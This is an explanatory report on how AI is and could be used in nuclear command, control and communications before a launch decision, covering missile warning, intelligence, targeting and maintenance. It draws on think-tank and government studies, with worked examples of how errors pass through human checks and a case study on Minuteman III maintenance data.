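# AI in nuclear operations before the launch decision: missile warning, intelligence analysis, maintenance and target identification

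## What happens before a nuclear launch order, and what kind of AI is involved?

Nuclear operations are the activities through which a state manages its deployed nuclear forces in peace, crisis and war, from routine surveillance and upkeep to carrying out an order to fire. Most of the work comes before that order and consists of watching for missiles, judging what an adversary intends, maintaining weapons and radars, and locating targets. Worries about artificial intelligence (AI) and nuclear weapons usually focus on the last step, where the United States has pledged to keep a human in the loop. Software has done part of the earlier work for decades, and newer forms of AI could take on more of it.

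An AI tool may seem less dangerous the further it is from the launch decision, which is an authorised leader's choice to use nuclear weapons. For example, a program that predicts which pump will fail next seems harmless compared with one that reports incoming warheads. Testing this assumption requires understanding the steps between a sensor reading and a launch order, and the quite different technologies called AI.

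### From a suspected launch to a possible order

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures that inform leaders and carry their orders. According to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), the American version may comprise more than 200 separate ground, space and airborne systems. In the United States, only the president can order nuclear use, whereas India and Pakistan have collective bodies that oversee nuclear decisions. China runs a simpler system than the American one, with less Cold War hardware to replace. This section describes the American sequence in simplified form.

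A ballistic missile burns its engines for the first few minutes of flight. Infrared satellites detect the heat, typically within a minute or so, and software estimates whether it comes from a missile and where the missile is heading. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes this software as rule-based. The software passes its result to human operators, who check that the sensor is working properly, look for the same event in other data, and find out whether anyone had announced a space launch or a missile test. A warning that missiles have already been launched is called tactical warning.

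Some minutes later the missile climbs high enough for ground-based radars to track it. Radar can help expose false alarms because it works on a different physical principle. A glint of sunlight, for example, can set off an infrared sensor but returns no radar echo. In attack characterisation, warning officers use both kinds of data to try to work out how many missiles are coming, from where and towards what.

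If the threat still looks real, senior commanders confer, and they may bring in the president and close advisers. The officers describe the attack and the available responses, and the president may choose one or wait. An order to fire goes out as a short coded message, called an Emergency Action Message, and crews confirm that it is authentic before acting on it. Older rule-following software already handles the transmission of these messages, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study written at CNA, an American research organisation, for the US State Department.

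There is very little time for all of this. An intercontinental missile takes roughly 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile from a submarine near the coast might take half that or less. Detection and assessment take up the first several minutes. Public estimates commonly give about five minutes from a president's order to the launch of missiles from silos, and longer for submarines. A president who wanted to launch the silo missiles before the incoming warheads landed might therefore have ten minutes to decide, perhaps fewer. These figures are rounded and unofficial. A state with second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, can also choose to let the deadline pass.

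McDonnell and colleagues assume that nuclear weapons are most likely to be used as a result of a major conventional war. If they are right, a suspicious signal would probably arrive during such a war, when the people receiving it already expected a nuclear attack and their sensors and networks might be under attack.

### Where the four jobs fit

Missile warning is the opening stage of the sequence. Intelligence analysis starts much earlier. Its purpose in this setting is strategic warning: notice, hours to months ahead, that an adversary may be preparing to attack. Such an assessment need not trigger a leaders' conference, but it colours how everyone in the conference reads an ambiguous radar track. (Usage varies. Saltini and colleagues include launch detection under "strategic warning" as well.)

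Target identification supplies much of the content of the options on the president's list, especially counterforce options, which are attacks on an adversary's nuclear forces rather than on its cities or industry. Saltini and colleagues describe something like a loop, in which warning data feed the decision-support systems that assemble a picture for commanders, and both then feed the target databases. In their example, sensors detect a new launch, decision-support systems analyse its trajectory and potential impact, and "adaptive" targeting functions can then quickly re-rank targets and response options. Such software would be running while leaders were still deciding, not only during peacetime planning.

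Every stage depends on maintenance, so it has no single place in the sequence. Satellites, radars, communication links and missiles all have to work when needed, possibly after years on standby.

McDonnell and colleagues carve up the territory in another way. They list eight functions of nuclear operations:

1. Targeting
2. Employment planning (working out which weapons would go to which targets, and how)
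3. Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance
4. Early warning and attack characterisation
5. Active air and missile defence
6. Leadership decision-making, or command and control
7. Communications
8. Battle damage assessment (finding out what a strike did)

The study leaves maintenance out of its main list of functions, which covers only those that are "explicitly operational in nature", and discusses upkeep elsewhere. That choice is defensible, but it means the country-by-country grid of AI uses has no row for maintenance. As a result, the best open survey of what each country is doing has the least information on maintenance, the use that looks safest.

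### Old automation and newer learning

Automation in nuclear operations predates modern AI. In the late 1950s the United States began operating the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), an air-defence network against Soviet bombers. It took in data from hundreds of radars, correlated the tracks of incoming aircraft, and cued fighters and missiles to intercept them. Large numbers of people had previously done this work quickly by hand. McDonnell and colleagues call SAGE the world's first computer network and count it as artificial intelligence "by 1950s standards". They write that the United States relied more on automation as missiles replaced bombers and warning times shrank from hours to minutes.

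SAGE is rule-based automation, in which a program follows instructions that people wrote. In launch detection, the example closest to a nuclear decision, the program reports a missile if the signal brightens and moves in a specified way. The same input always gives the same output, and an engineer can read the rules to find out why an alarm went off. Mishra and Reiner note that security planners have historically favoured transparent systems like this for nuclear work.

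In machine learning, a training procedure adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large body of examples, so no one has to write the rules by hand. A model trained for pattern recognition then sorts new data into the classes it was trained on. For example, a model trained on thousands of satellite images might distinguish mobile missile launchers from ordinary lorries. McDonnell and colleagues judge that the United States is almost certainly pursuing this. The most capable models of this type use deep learning, which passes data through many layers of computation. They handle images and acoustic signals far better than handwritten rules do, but engineers cannot read the reason for a given answer directly from the model, as SAGE's designers could from its rules.

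Anomaly detection is useful when there are few examples of the event it is meant to detect, because the model learns normal behaviour and flags departures from it. For instance, software could learn the usual traffic on an NC3 network and alert staff to a possible intrusion. McDonnell and colleagues estimate that American work on machine learning for monitoring these networks is very likely at the exploratory stage. A flagged anomaly could come from a hostile intruder, but it could also have a harmless cause, such as a technician installing a new router.

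As an example of prediction, Mishra and Reiner describe algorithms that search historical data for the patterns that precede equipment failures, so that crews can replace a part before it breaks.

Language models are the newest type of AI involved. They learn from enormous quantities of text and produce new text in reply to a request, so they are suited to summarising reports, translating intercepts or drafting assessments. The public evidence of their use near nuclear weapons is mostly indirect. Saltini and colleagues cite OpenAI's partnership with the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, where researchers with security clearances test the company's reasoning models on advanced research tasks, including nuclear scenarios. They conclude from this and from official statements that the integration of cutting-edge AI is "highly likely" to be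 under way already. The laboratory evidence supports a weaker conclusion, because these laboratories design weapons and maintain their reliability but do not run the warning network. A model could greatly help a physicist at Los Alamos without affecting anything a president would see in a crisis.

Data fusion combines several sensors or reports into one picture or score, and can use any of these techniques. SAGE used rules. A recent example is Pathfinder, a tool at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the American and Canadian organisation that watches for air and missile attack. Mishra and Reiner report that Pathfinder combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors that were previously in separate systems, which lets operators assess threats faster.

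Learned models are a newer addition to a great deal of old automation, and how far they have spread into missile warning is uncertain. McDonnell and colleagues could not establish whether the United States had gone beyond "classic AI", their term for the older kind, in tactical warning. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, still describes the early-warning systems in service as semi-automated and says that advances in AI could improve how their data are processed, verified and presented.

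### How a detection tool goes wrong

Many detection tools produce a score rather than a yes or no, so someone has to choose the threshold above which the tool raises an alarm. A false positive is an alarm with no real event behind it, and a false negative is a real event that the tool misses. Lowering the threshold catches more real events but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both kinds of error requires better sensors, more independent evidence or a better model.

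The appropriate threshold depends on the consequences of a mistake. A false positive in maintenance may lead a crew to replace a sound part, while one in missile warning may leave a president with ten minutes to decide how to respond. Missing a real attack could be worse still, so operators can't simply make the warning system less sensitive.

The base rate, which is how common the real event is among everything the system examines, also matters. A warning tool that errs once in a million checks and makes a million checks a day will raise about one false alarm daily. No country has ever come under nuclear missile attack, so every attack alarm from such a tool would have been false, despite its low error rate. Maintenance has a higher base rate because parts fail often, and each failure adds to the record from which a model can learn.

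Distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, is the hardest of these problems to anticipate. A warning model can learn from missile tests, space launches and simulations, but a real war could bring jamming, decoys, damaged satellites and missiles that nobody has observed in flight. Mishra and Reiner point out that narrow AI, built for one bounded task, often needs retraining when its environment changes. There would be no time to retrain a model during a missile attack. The model may also keep producing confident scores after its accuracy has collapsed, because the scores reflect what it learned in training.

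### What outsiders can know

AI has become more prominent in American nuclear policy. Mishra and Reiner observe that the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, then the Pentagon's main public statement of nuclear policy, did not mention AI directly. By 2025 US Strategic Command, which operates the country's nuclear forces, was giving AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) its own section in its annual statement to Congress, and its commander was calling AI "central" to modernisation.

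His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has taken the same approach. The Senate confirmed him in November 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. At the command's 2026 Deterrence Symposium, he listed AI integration among the Pentagon's current projects, along with new NC3 and the replacement of all three legs of the nuclear triad (land-based missiles, submarines and bombers), according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*. In an August speech covered in Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*, he warned that adversaries might use AI to speed up their targeting or strengthen their cyberattacks in ways that leave less time for decisions and raise the risk of escalation.

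Statements like these are not a full inventory, and governments keep the most important details secret: which models run where, what data and thresholds they use, and what mistakes they have made. Public discussion is limited even in Congress. At a hearing on the 2026 budget, the senator who opened the session deferred fuller discussion of threats to a classified meeting, according to a transcript from U.S. Strategic Command.

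McDonnell and colleagues tried to work around the secrecy by using open sources in English, Russian and Mandarin. Each entry in their grid combines two judgements, probability and seriousness. They express probability in the terms US intelligence agencies use: "likely" means 55 to 80 percent, "very likely" 80 to 95, and "almost certainly" 95 to 99. Seriousness means how far a state has taken a particular use of AI, not how dangerous that use is.

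| Grade of seriousness | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Not applicable | The technology does not suit the task |
| Doable | Possibly useful, but with no known move to explore, pursue or reject it |
| Exploring | The state is seriously considering the use, with no known concrete steps |
| Pursuing | The state is making an active effort |
| Implemented | The state has applied the technology to the task |
| Rejected | The state took up the idea and abandoned it |

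"Likely exploring" means only that there is a 55 to 80 percent chance that a government is thinking seriously about something.

The footnotes show that the evidence behind the grades varies a lot. McDonnell and colleagues write that the United States has "definitely" automated the fusion of sensor data for tactical warning, citing a visit one of them made to a radar station on Cape Cod in January 2014. They grade American use of language processing to judge the risk of aggression as "probably exploring", because universities and non-profit groups already build models to predict conflict and the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies could reasonably be expected to do the same. They see a "roughly even chance" that China is pursuing AI for early warning, but say they found no direct evidence in credible Chinese sources. They inferred it from China's wider military interest in AI, its commentary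 on American spending and its own complaints about weak early warning.

This is careful work, and its candour about sources makes it more useful. But the grid was completed in 2022, before language models came into wide use, and it records adoption rather than performance, so a grade of "implemented" doesn't show how often the tool is wrong. Outsiders mostly have to estimate error rates from civilian and conventional military systems, and those figures may not carry over to nuclear data because of distribution shift.

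## What does it mean for an AI tool to be far from a launch decision?

Almost nobody in the public debate wants AI to order a nuclear strike, but many of the same people accept AI in jobs far from the launch decision, or at least worry about it much less.

The head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which builds and maintains American warheads, makes a version of this claim in War on the Rocks' *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*. He separates designing and building warheads, where he thinks AI can do good, from decisions about using them, which belong to the president alone. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Peters (2026) opposes reducing human involvement in launch decisions but wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how conflicts escalate. Shanahan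 (2025), a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warns at length in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* about AI in systems that seem far from a launch decision. But he also expects AI to add clear value at minimal risk in warhead design, weapon safety and scientific discovery.

### Which uses count as distant

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, offers a short list. CSIS's *Left of Launch* places four areas "far left" of a decision to launch:

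- Security and defence
- Intelligence activities, and indications and warning (watching for signs that an attack may be coming)
- Modelling and simulation, optimisation and data analytics
- Logistics and maintenance

CSIS wants the nuclear community to assess these areas, which it does not call safe, and probably to manage the risks wherever keeping AI out isn't feasible.

In February 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, founded in 1945 by scientists from the atomic bomb project, held a one-day workshop for 30 people from government, universities, think tanks and funders. According to its *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), one presenter said that using AI for logistics and predictive maintenance should pose little if any danger to stability or nuclear control. The wider group agreed about maintenance, and thought AI might even help keep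 the weapons safe and secure.

Presenters also gave a reason that applies beyond maintenance. They were less worried, at least in principle, about outputs that people can validate without time pressure than about outputs that support a rapid decision and that nobody can validate.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) held a larger roundtable in February 2026, with more than 60 participants. They sorted possible uses of AI into eight categories, from research to "force direction", which covers carrying out launch orders. They agreed that the risks varied greatly between categories. FAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) recommends starting with bounded uses such as maintenance, logistics and the first sorting of satellite images.

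The three classifications mostly agree at the extremes and differ in the middle. A dash means that the source gives no clear placement.

| Use | CSIS | FAS workshop, 2025 | FAS roundtable, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance and logistics | Far left of launch | Little risk, possible safety gain | Among the first uses to try |
| Research, modelling and simulation | Far left of launch | Promising, but with poorly understood risks | Possibly less risky |
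| Intelligence and surveillance | Far left of launch | More worrying with generative AI | Manageable, and may reduce risk |
| Early warning | – | Low-stakes with rule-based software | Combining sensor data may raise the risk of accidental error |
| Planning and targeting | – | Higher risk | – |
| Decision support | – | Higher risk | Potentially extreme risk |

The 2025 participants listed early warning among the low-stakes uses, even though it comes minutes before a possible launch and a ranking by distance should put it near the dangerous end. They had in mind the older, rule-based software that merges several streams of data. Their conclusions suggest that they were grading uses by the conditions under which they thought AI most beneficial, which were that the stakes are low, success is easy to measure, real data exist and people can oversee the work. A use can meet most of those conditions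 and still be close to a launch decision.

All of this is expert opinion from two unclassified meetings, where nobody measured how often a tool failed. The agreement on maintenance still carries some weight, because the 2025 participants disagreed about much else, including whether senior leaders would trust AI more or less than their subordinates do.

### Two meanings of "left of launch"

"Left of launch" means before launch on a timeline that runs from left to right, but people may use it to refer to different launches. In the CSIS list, the launch is one's own, so an AI use on the far left is remote from the decision to fire. Missile-defence planners mean the adversary's launch, and for them acting left of launch means disabling missiles before they fly.

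The missile-defence meaning goes back at least to November 2014, when the heads of the US Army and Navy wrote to Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel. According to the Arms Control Association's *Missile Defense Cost Rises Amid Concerns*, they warned that missile threats were outpacing American defences and that the existing approach was financially unsustainable. Karako's *The Missile Defeat Review in Context* quotes the service chiefs calling for a cheaper mix that includes "left-of-launch" and other non-kinetic defences, such as jamming or cyberattack, which don't physically strike the missile.

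The term "left of launch" now covers physical attacks too. CSIS's *AI at the Nexus of Nuclear Deterrence* defines a left-of-launch operation as an attack on the adversary's ability to launch missiles, and includes the adversary's NC3 among the targets. The White House's *The Iron Dome for America*, the order behind the missile shield now called Golden Dome, calls for capabilities "to defeat missile attacks prior to launch". According to The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, the general in charge of Golden Dome has said it will include left-of-launch counterattacks, and Russia and China have objected in a joint statement.

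The ambiguity matters because the same software can fit both meanings. The CSIS list includes a vision model that detects an adversary's mobile missile launchers as they move, while a human keeps control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The article on pre-emptive operations describes AI searching similar imagery for launch sites so that forces can act before the missiles are launched. "Distance from launch" refers only to the gap before a country's own decision, so an American planner could truthfully call such a model far from an American nuclear launch, even though a Chinese planner might see it as the opening step of an attack on China's deterrent.

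### What distance consists of

An AI tool's distance from a launch decision depends on at least four things: the number of checks on its output, the time available for them, the independence of the other evidence, and whether anyone can undo an error. A tool may be far from the decision by one of these measures and close by another.

A check is any point at which a person or another system could catch an error and stop it. Missile warning has many checks, from the operators' first test of the sensor to the commanders' conference. Only one person might read a language model's summary of intelligence reports before it goes into a briefing. If distance is measured only by the number of checks, the summary could be closer to the president than the missile alarm is.

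A maintenance crew may have days to check an AI tool's output, but checks on a missile warning have to fit into a few minutes. In a paper that FAS circulated before its 2025 workshop, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute doubted that there would be enough time in a missile attack to verify an AI system's conclusions independently. Extra time also leaves room for diplomacy and other slow human channels, which one panelist at the FAS roundtable argued can calm a crisis.

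But time helps only if someone uses it to check for errors. A wrong entry could sit unchecked in a target database for years and then appear on a screen during a crisis, when people would have only minutes to catch it.

Later evidence is independent if it could be right even when the earlier evidence is wrong. In missile warning, ground radar provides such evidence because, unlike the satellites, it does not rely on heat. Two analysts who read the same fused display are much less independent. Shanahan adds that nuclear decision-makers may not know that AI in a conventional intelligence system has shaped their picture of events. A leader who receives two reports based on the same model's output could mistake them for two separate pieces of evidence. CSIS notes that AI far from the launch decision may not be "immediately recognizable to senior decisionmakers", which, on Shanahan's argument,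 is a reason to examine those uses more closely.

Some errors are also easy to undo. A crew that replaces a working pump by mistake wastes only the part. Analysts can withdraw a mistaken intelligence assessment, but if leaders have already raised their forces' alert level, the adversary may have noticed and responded. The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* reports a possible example from spring 2026, which it attributes to the Pentagon. An AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly flagged a Chinese ship as carrying components related to nuclear weapons, and American forces nearly boarded it. This second-hand account comes from a partisan news site and needs caution. If it is accurate, the mistake was easy to correct before the ship was boarded but would have been very hard to undo afterward.

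*Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, offers a similar framework. It ties the risk of a particular use to the role of humans, the degree to which the AI becomes a single point of failure, and AI's effect on the balance between offence and defence. The human role overlaps with the number of checks, and checks that are not independent leave a single point of failure. The offence-defence balance has no counterpart in the four parts of distance.

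These properties can change as a tool's use changes. A program that sorts satellite images for analysts in peacetime could later supply targets during a war, when there is less time and fewer people read its output. FAS calls this "function creep" and recommends firebreaks, meaning new review, testing and authorisation before a support tool moves to a more sensitive job. An accurate description of a tool's distance from a launch decision should therefore include its job and the conditions of use as well as the software.

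### How an error gets through

Checks, time and independence fit together in a basic rule of probability:

*Chance that an error reaches the decision = chance of the error × chance that check 1 misses it × chance that check 2 misses it, given that check 1 did × chance that check 3 misses it, given that checks 1 and 2 did*

Further checks extend the chain in the same way. A lack of time raises the miss rates, since a check that nobody has time to perform misses every error. The words "given that" account for whether the checks are independent. If two checks are independent, the chance that one misses the error is the same whether or not the other missed it.

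Suppose a model labels a lorry park as a missile base, and three people review the label. One examines the original photograph, another checks intercepted radio traffic, and the third looks at a radar satellite image. If each misses 1 error in 10 (an invented figure) and their mistakes are unrelated, 1 error in 1,000 gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose the second and third reviewers only look at the display that the first one used. Any error that got past the first reviewer probably looks convincing on that display, so the other two each miss half of the errors that reach them. The result is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 25 errors in 1,000. Three reviewers still sign off, but 25 times as many errors get through.

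Adding more people at the same screen is a poor remedy. If each of them also missed half, five more reviewers would be needed to bring the figure back to about 1 in 1,000. One extra reviewer who used a separate source and missed 1 in 10 would lower the figure more than three extra people at the same screen.

The number of outputs matters too. Suppose the model produces 1,000 labels a day and gets 1 in 100 wrong. That makes 3,650 errors a year, of which about 4 would pass three independent checks and about 91 would pass the checks that share a display. A tool that is far from the launch decision but runs constantly could therefore send more errors towards decision-makers than a closer tool that rarely produces an output.

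This arithmetic has limits. An error that reaches a leader doesn't necessarily cause a launch, because the leader may ignore it or wait. The chain also describes false positives better than false negatives. People can review an alarm, but if a model misses a missile base, there may be nothing on the screen to review.

A bigger limitation is that nobody outside government can put real numbers into the formula. The miss rate of one half did not come from an experiment, and finding out how often people catch a machine's mistakes would take evidence. Participants at the 2025 FAS workshop knew of no agreed American metrics for judging proposals to add AI to NC3. Without real numbers, the formula is mainly useful for finding checks that look separate but aren't.

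### Where the rule could fail

An error made far from a launch decision could enter something that every later check relies on, such as a target database, a map or the record of which sensors are working. In the invented example, suppose the first reviewer still misses 1 error in 10, but the other two rely on a record that contains the same mistake and so miss every error that reaches them. Then 100 errors in 1,000 get through, and adding more checks based on that record would not reduce the number.

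Shanahan warns that errors from flawed models or an adversary's tampering could spread through connected systems, and that small mistakes could have disproportionate effects once those systems contain several AI models. By his count, the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and many conventional networks feed into them or could do so. Participants at the FAS workshop also worried that, because conventional and nuclear forces share systems, people might use an analysis for a purpose its makers never intended.

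Shanahan explains how an error in an AI tool far from the launch decision could affect that decision, but he gives no documented case of this happening. He also says that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command enterprise in a real crisis, so it is hard to estimate how large or small the danger is. Distance still has an advantage, because people have years to find a mistake made years before a crisis, provided that someone is looking for it.

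The rule could also fail when the AI makes no errors. An adversary may react to a capability that nobody has used, for instance by preparing to fire earlier because it fears losing its ability to launch a second strike. The formula counts only mistakes, so it would assign zero risk to a model that finds launchers with perfect accuracy. The offence-defence balance in the CNAS framework is important in such cases.

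Even AI that helps design warheads may affect adversaries' decisions. In the War on the Rocks article, the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration says he wants new weapons, which AI would help to design, "in a timeframe that will influence adversary decision-making". He means that faster development would discourage rivals from seeking an advantage. But if it can do that, it can also influence them in ways he doesn't intend, long before any president considers a launch.

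Whether either failure occurs will depend on the particular job: what its output feeds into, and whether a rival has reason to fear it.

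## Is AI for maintenance and base security low-risk?

Participants at the Federation of American Scientists workshop in 2025 agreed that AI for maintenance carries little risk. Whether they are right depends on which failures count. Nuclear weapons must always work when an authorised leader orders their use and must never go off otherwise. McDonnell and colleagues call this the "always/never dilemma". A measure that serves one demand can hurt the other. For example, a lock that stops every unauthorised user may also stop a crew with a valid order.

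Maintenance AI best fits the low-risk label when judged by the "never" demand, because it is unlikely to cause a launch that nobody ordered. Its mistakes are more likely to leave a weapon that doesn't work. McDonnell and colleagues argue that this kind of failure is no safer. A country whose nuclear strike failed would have shown that it was willing to attack but unable to do so properly, and its target would have a strong incentive to launch its own nuclear weapons before the attacker could try again.

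### How a model predicts a fault

Maintenance crews have traditionally serviced equipment on a fixed schedule or waited for it to break. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center describes the US Air Force's alternative, Condition Based Maintenance Plus, as maintenance based on evidence of need. It lists two methods. One is reliability analysis, which draws on how long parts of a given type tend to last. The other runs algorithms on sensor data.

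Maintenance software for a hypothetical cooling pump in a missile silo would start with the pump's age, past repairs, and readings such as temperature, vibration and motor current. From the records of many such pumps, a model learns what normal wear looks like, perhaps a slow rise in current over ten years, and the software compares this pump with that pattern. If the records contain plenty of failures, the software can estimate how long the pump has left or how likely it is to fail soon. If failures are rare, it may only be able to give an anomaly score, which measures how unusual the pump looks. A person, or a rule that a person wrote, then determines whether to send a crew.

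An anomaly score is weaker evidence of a fault than a probability is, because harmless changes can also raise it. The model may also miss a fault that develops in every pump at the same rate, because it could learn to treat the fault as normal ageing.

When the model does give a reliable probability, the decision to inspect follows from two costs. An inspection is worthwhile when:

*chance of a fault × cost of missing it > cost of inspecting*

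The threshold is therefore the cost of inspecting divided by the cost of missing a fault. Suppose an inspection costs $2,000, and a missed fault costs $100,000 in emergency repairs and lost readiness. The threshold is 2 percent. Suppose also that a model sorts 400 pumps into three groups: 10 with a 10 percent chance of a fault, 40 with a 3 percent chance, and 350 with a 0.5 percent chance. (All these figures are invented.)

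| Pumps inspected | Cost of inspections | Expected cost of missed faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $395,000 | $395,000 |
| The 10 riskiest | $20,000 | $295,000 | $315,000 |
| The 50 above the threshold | $100,000 | $175,000 | $275,000 |
| All 400 | $800,000 | $0 | $800,000 |

Inspecting only the 50 pumps above the threshold is the cheapest option, but 44 percent of the expected faults are in the 350 pumps that nobody opens.

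If a missed fault cost $1 million, the threshold would fall to 0.2 percent. Every pump's fault risk would exceed that, so the crew should inspect all 400. The model therefore saves the most work on parts whose failure matters least. For the most critical parts, it can help a crew decide what to inspect first but gives them little reason to skip any inspections.

Inspections can sometimes do harm around nuclear weapons, which the example leaves out. In 1980 a technician servicing a Titan II missile near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a socket that punctured a fuel tank. The missile exploded hours later and killed an airman, though the warhead did not detonate. Avoiding unnecessary work on missiles would improve safety.

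### What the military has measured

The best-known fielded system is for aircraft. AFLCMC's *PANDA* describes software that uses sensor data and maintenance history to predict when components will fail, in a programme that saves "thousands of maintenance hours every year". Hardin's *Rapid Sustainment Office's Condition Based Maintenance Plus artificial intelligence toolkit* reports that the Air Force has made PANDA its official system for predictive maintenance and could expand it to missiles. This does not show that missile crews use it.

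The number of hours saved measures labour, not the accuracy of the software's predictions. To judge accuracy, an outsider would need to know how many failures the software caught, how many it missed and how many needless inspections it caused. No such figures appear to be public for American nuclear missiles.

Evidence from the wider military is also thin. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. Its *Military Readiness* (2022) found that the Pentagon had told the services to begin predictive maintenance 20 years earlier, but that they had made limited progress until recently. According to Naval Technology's coverage of the findings, the services did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts. Officials told the auditors that unscheduled repairs had fallen where units did use predictive maintenance. Their report is encouraging, but it comes from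 the organisations running the programmes, and GAO found that they had not consistently tracked the use of predictive maintenance.

GAO described practical obstacles, including shortages of personnel, parts and technology, and a military culture that would take sustained leadership to change. The services had only begun to let units order a part before the old one broke, and a correct forecast is of limited use without the replacement. In August 2026, DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Air Force was still trying to work out what data AI maintenance tools need and how gaps in the data affect their results.

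### The Minuteman III data project

Nuclear missiles are a harder case than aircraft because they almost never fly. The Minuteman III, the American land-based missile, entered service in 1970 with a planned life of 10 years. GAO's *ICBM Modernization* (2025) reports that the Air Force keeps 400 of them deployed across three bases. The missile's replacement, Sentinel, is years late and will cost more than $140 billion by the Pentagon's estimate. In 2021 the Air Force told Congress that the Minuteman III would reach the end of its life in 2036, but it is now considering keeping the missile until 2050, as GAO noted again in 2026.

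The office that manages the Minuteman III considers this feasible, and its officials told GAO that the missile itself is performing well. They were less certain about the electronics. Diodes, resistors and capacitors could degrade to unacceptable levels, and some parts are hard to replace because manufacturers no longer make them. In May 2026, the Air Force asked industry how to extend the life of the guidance system, including its accelerometers and flight computers, to 2050, according to Govly's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center seeks information for Minuteman III Guidance System* (2026).

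Records that could help predict such faults are scattered. Breaking Defense's *Air Force seeks AI tool to help manage Minuteman III ICBM sustainment* (2026) reports that the programme keeps important data in about 60 disconnected systems, from shared networks to local hard drives. Staff spend many hours assembling the data by hand to answer questions such as when a part may need replacing. On 24 July 2026 the Air Force published a request for information about an AI agent, meaning software that can carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. The agent would draw on design drawings, maintenance records and other sources, and present the information in one interface in near-real time.

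The first phase would cover controlled unclassified information, which the government restricts but does not classify. Later phases could include data classified as secret. The notice gives the AI no role in launching or operating the missiles, according to Breaking Defense, and officials say those decisions belong to humans.

The project is at a very early stage. The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *MMIII Data Aggregation and Visualization Request for Information (RFI)* is market research with no funding or contract attached. Replies are due by 8 October 2026, but Breaking Defense reported an August deadline, so the Air Force may have extended it. Earlier attempts to combine the missile's data failed because of "a range of challenges".

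If this attempt succeeds, its most immediate benefit may be that someone can tell, just from seeing all three bases' records, that they have replaced the same part unusually often. Predicting how a capacitor will behave after 80 years is much harder, because no Minuteman III has been in service that long. The Air Force is also running fewer flight tests, which its officials call a critical source of data on reliability and accuracy. According to GAO, the Secretary of Defense allowed this reduction in 2020 to save parts. A model for the 2040s would therefore have to extrapolate from younger missiles and relatively few flights.

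### Warheads and supply chains

Warheads also age. The United States has not carried out a nuclear explosive test since 1992, so it relies on surveillance. Each year technicians take apart a sample of warheads and test their components, and the weapons laboratories use the results and computer simulations to judge whether each type still works. AI could plausibly compare X-ray images of parts or detect small changes in ageing materials. But the samples are small, and without explosive tests there are no new examples of failed detonations to train a model on.

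The use of AI in warhead surveillance is possible but not confirmed. OpenAI has a partnership with the laboratories, and there is a push to use AI in warhead design, but neither shows that a machine-learning model decides which warheads pass inspection.

The Pentagon has gone further with supply-chain software, awarding $31 million to Air (formerly Govini) to map the suppliers for its land-based missiles. ExecutiveBiz reports that the work will run until June 2029 and covers obsolete Minuteman III parts and purchasing for Sentinel. The work's stated purpose is to find gaps and assess risks in supply.

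McDonnell and colleagues propose more ambitious screening, in which AI would look for compromised microchips, parts from banned suppliers, software that an attacker could exploit, and wrongly calibrated fuses. As a real example of the problem, they cite the F-35 fighter, whose deliveries the Pentagon suspended in 2022 after finding Chinese alloys in the aircraft's magnets. But a program that searches purchasing records would probably miss an altered chip with convincing paperwork, so engineers would still need to test the chip itself.

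Global Strike Command, which runs the Air Force's nuclear missiles and bombers, already uses a storage-planning tool. Defense and Munitions reports that the tool has saved more than 50,000 hours of work and significantly reduced human error. These claims come from the vendor's side and need independent checking.

### Watching networks and people

The Air Force already uses AI to defend its ordinary computer networks. According to GovWin's *The Air Force’s Wide-Ranging Artificial Intelligence Efforts*, the 67th Cyberspace Wing uses it to analyse streams of security data and reduce false positives. This does not show that similar tools protect nuclear networks, where McDonnell and colleagues found only that the use of AI was probably being explored.

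Network monitoring is useful for both halves of the always/never requirement, since an intruder might block a valid order or try to forge one. It can also affect a launch decision much more directly than maintenance does. McDonnell and colleagues give the example of a headquarters that loses contact with several early-warning sensors. The cause could be a technical fault or an attack. If the AI software that technicians use to find routine faults, such as a broken router, wrongly labelled it an attack, a leader might escalate.

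A tool that only alerts staff is also safer than one that can disconnect equipment by itself. Automatic disconnection might stop an intruder within seconds, but a false positive could cut off a working sensor or launch centre when it is needed.

McDonnell and colleagues suggest that bases could use biometric locks, autonomous patrols, software that detects unusual activity around weapon stores, and monitoring of staff for insider threats. There is little public evidence about which of these guard nuclear weapons. A faulty biometric lock could shut out an authorised crew or admit an impostor. Guards who trust the system might not challenge someone it had wrongly approved. An adversary could also tamper with the system's training data.

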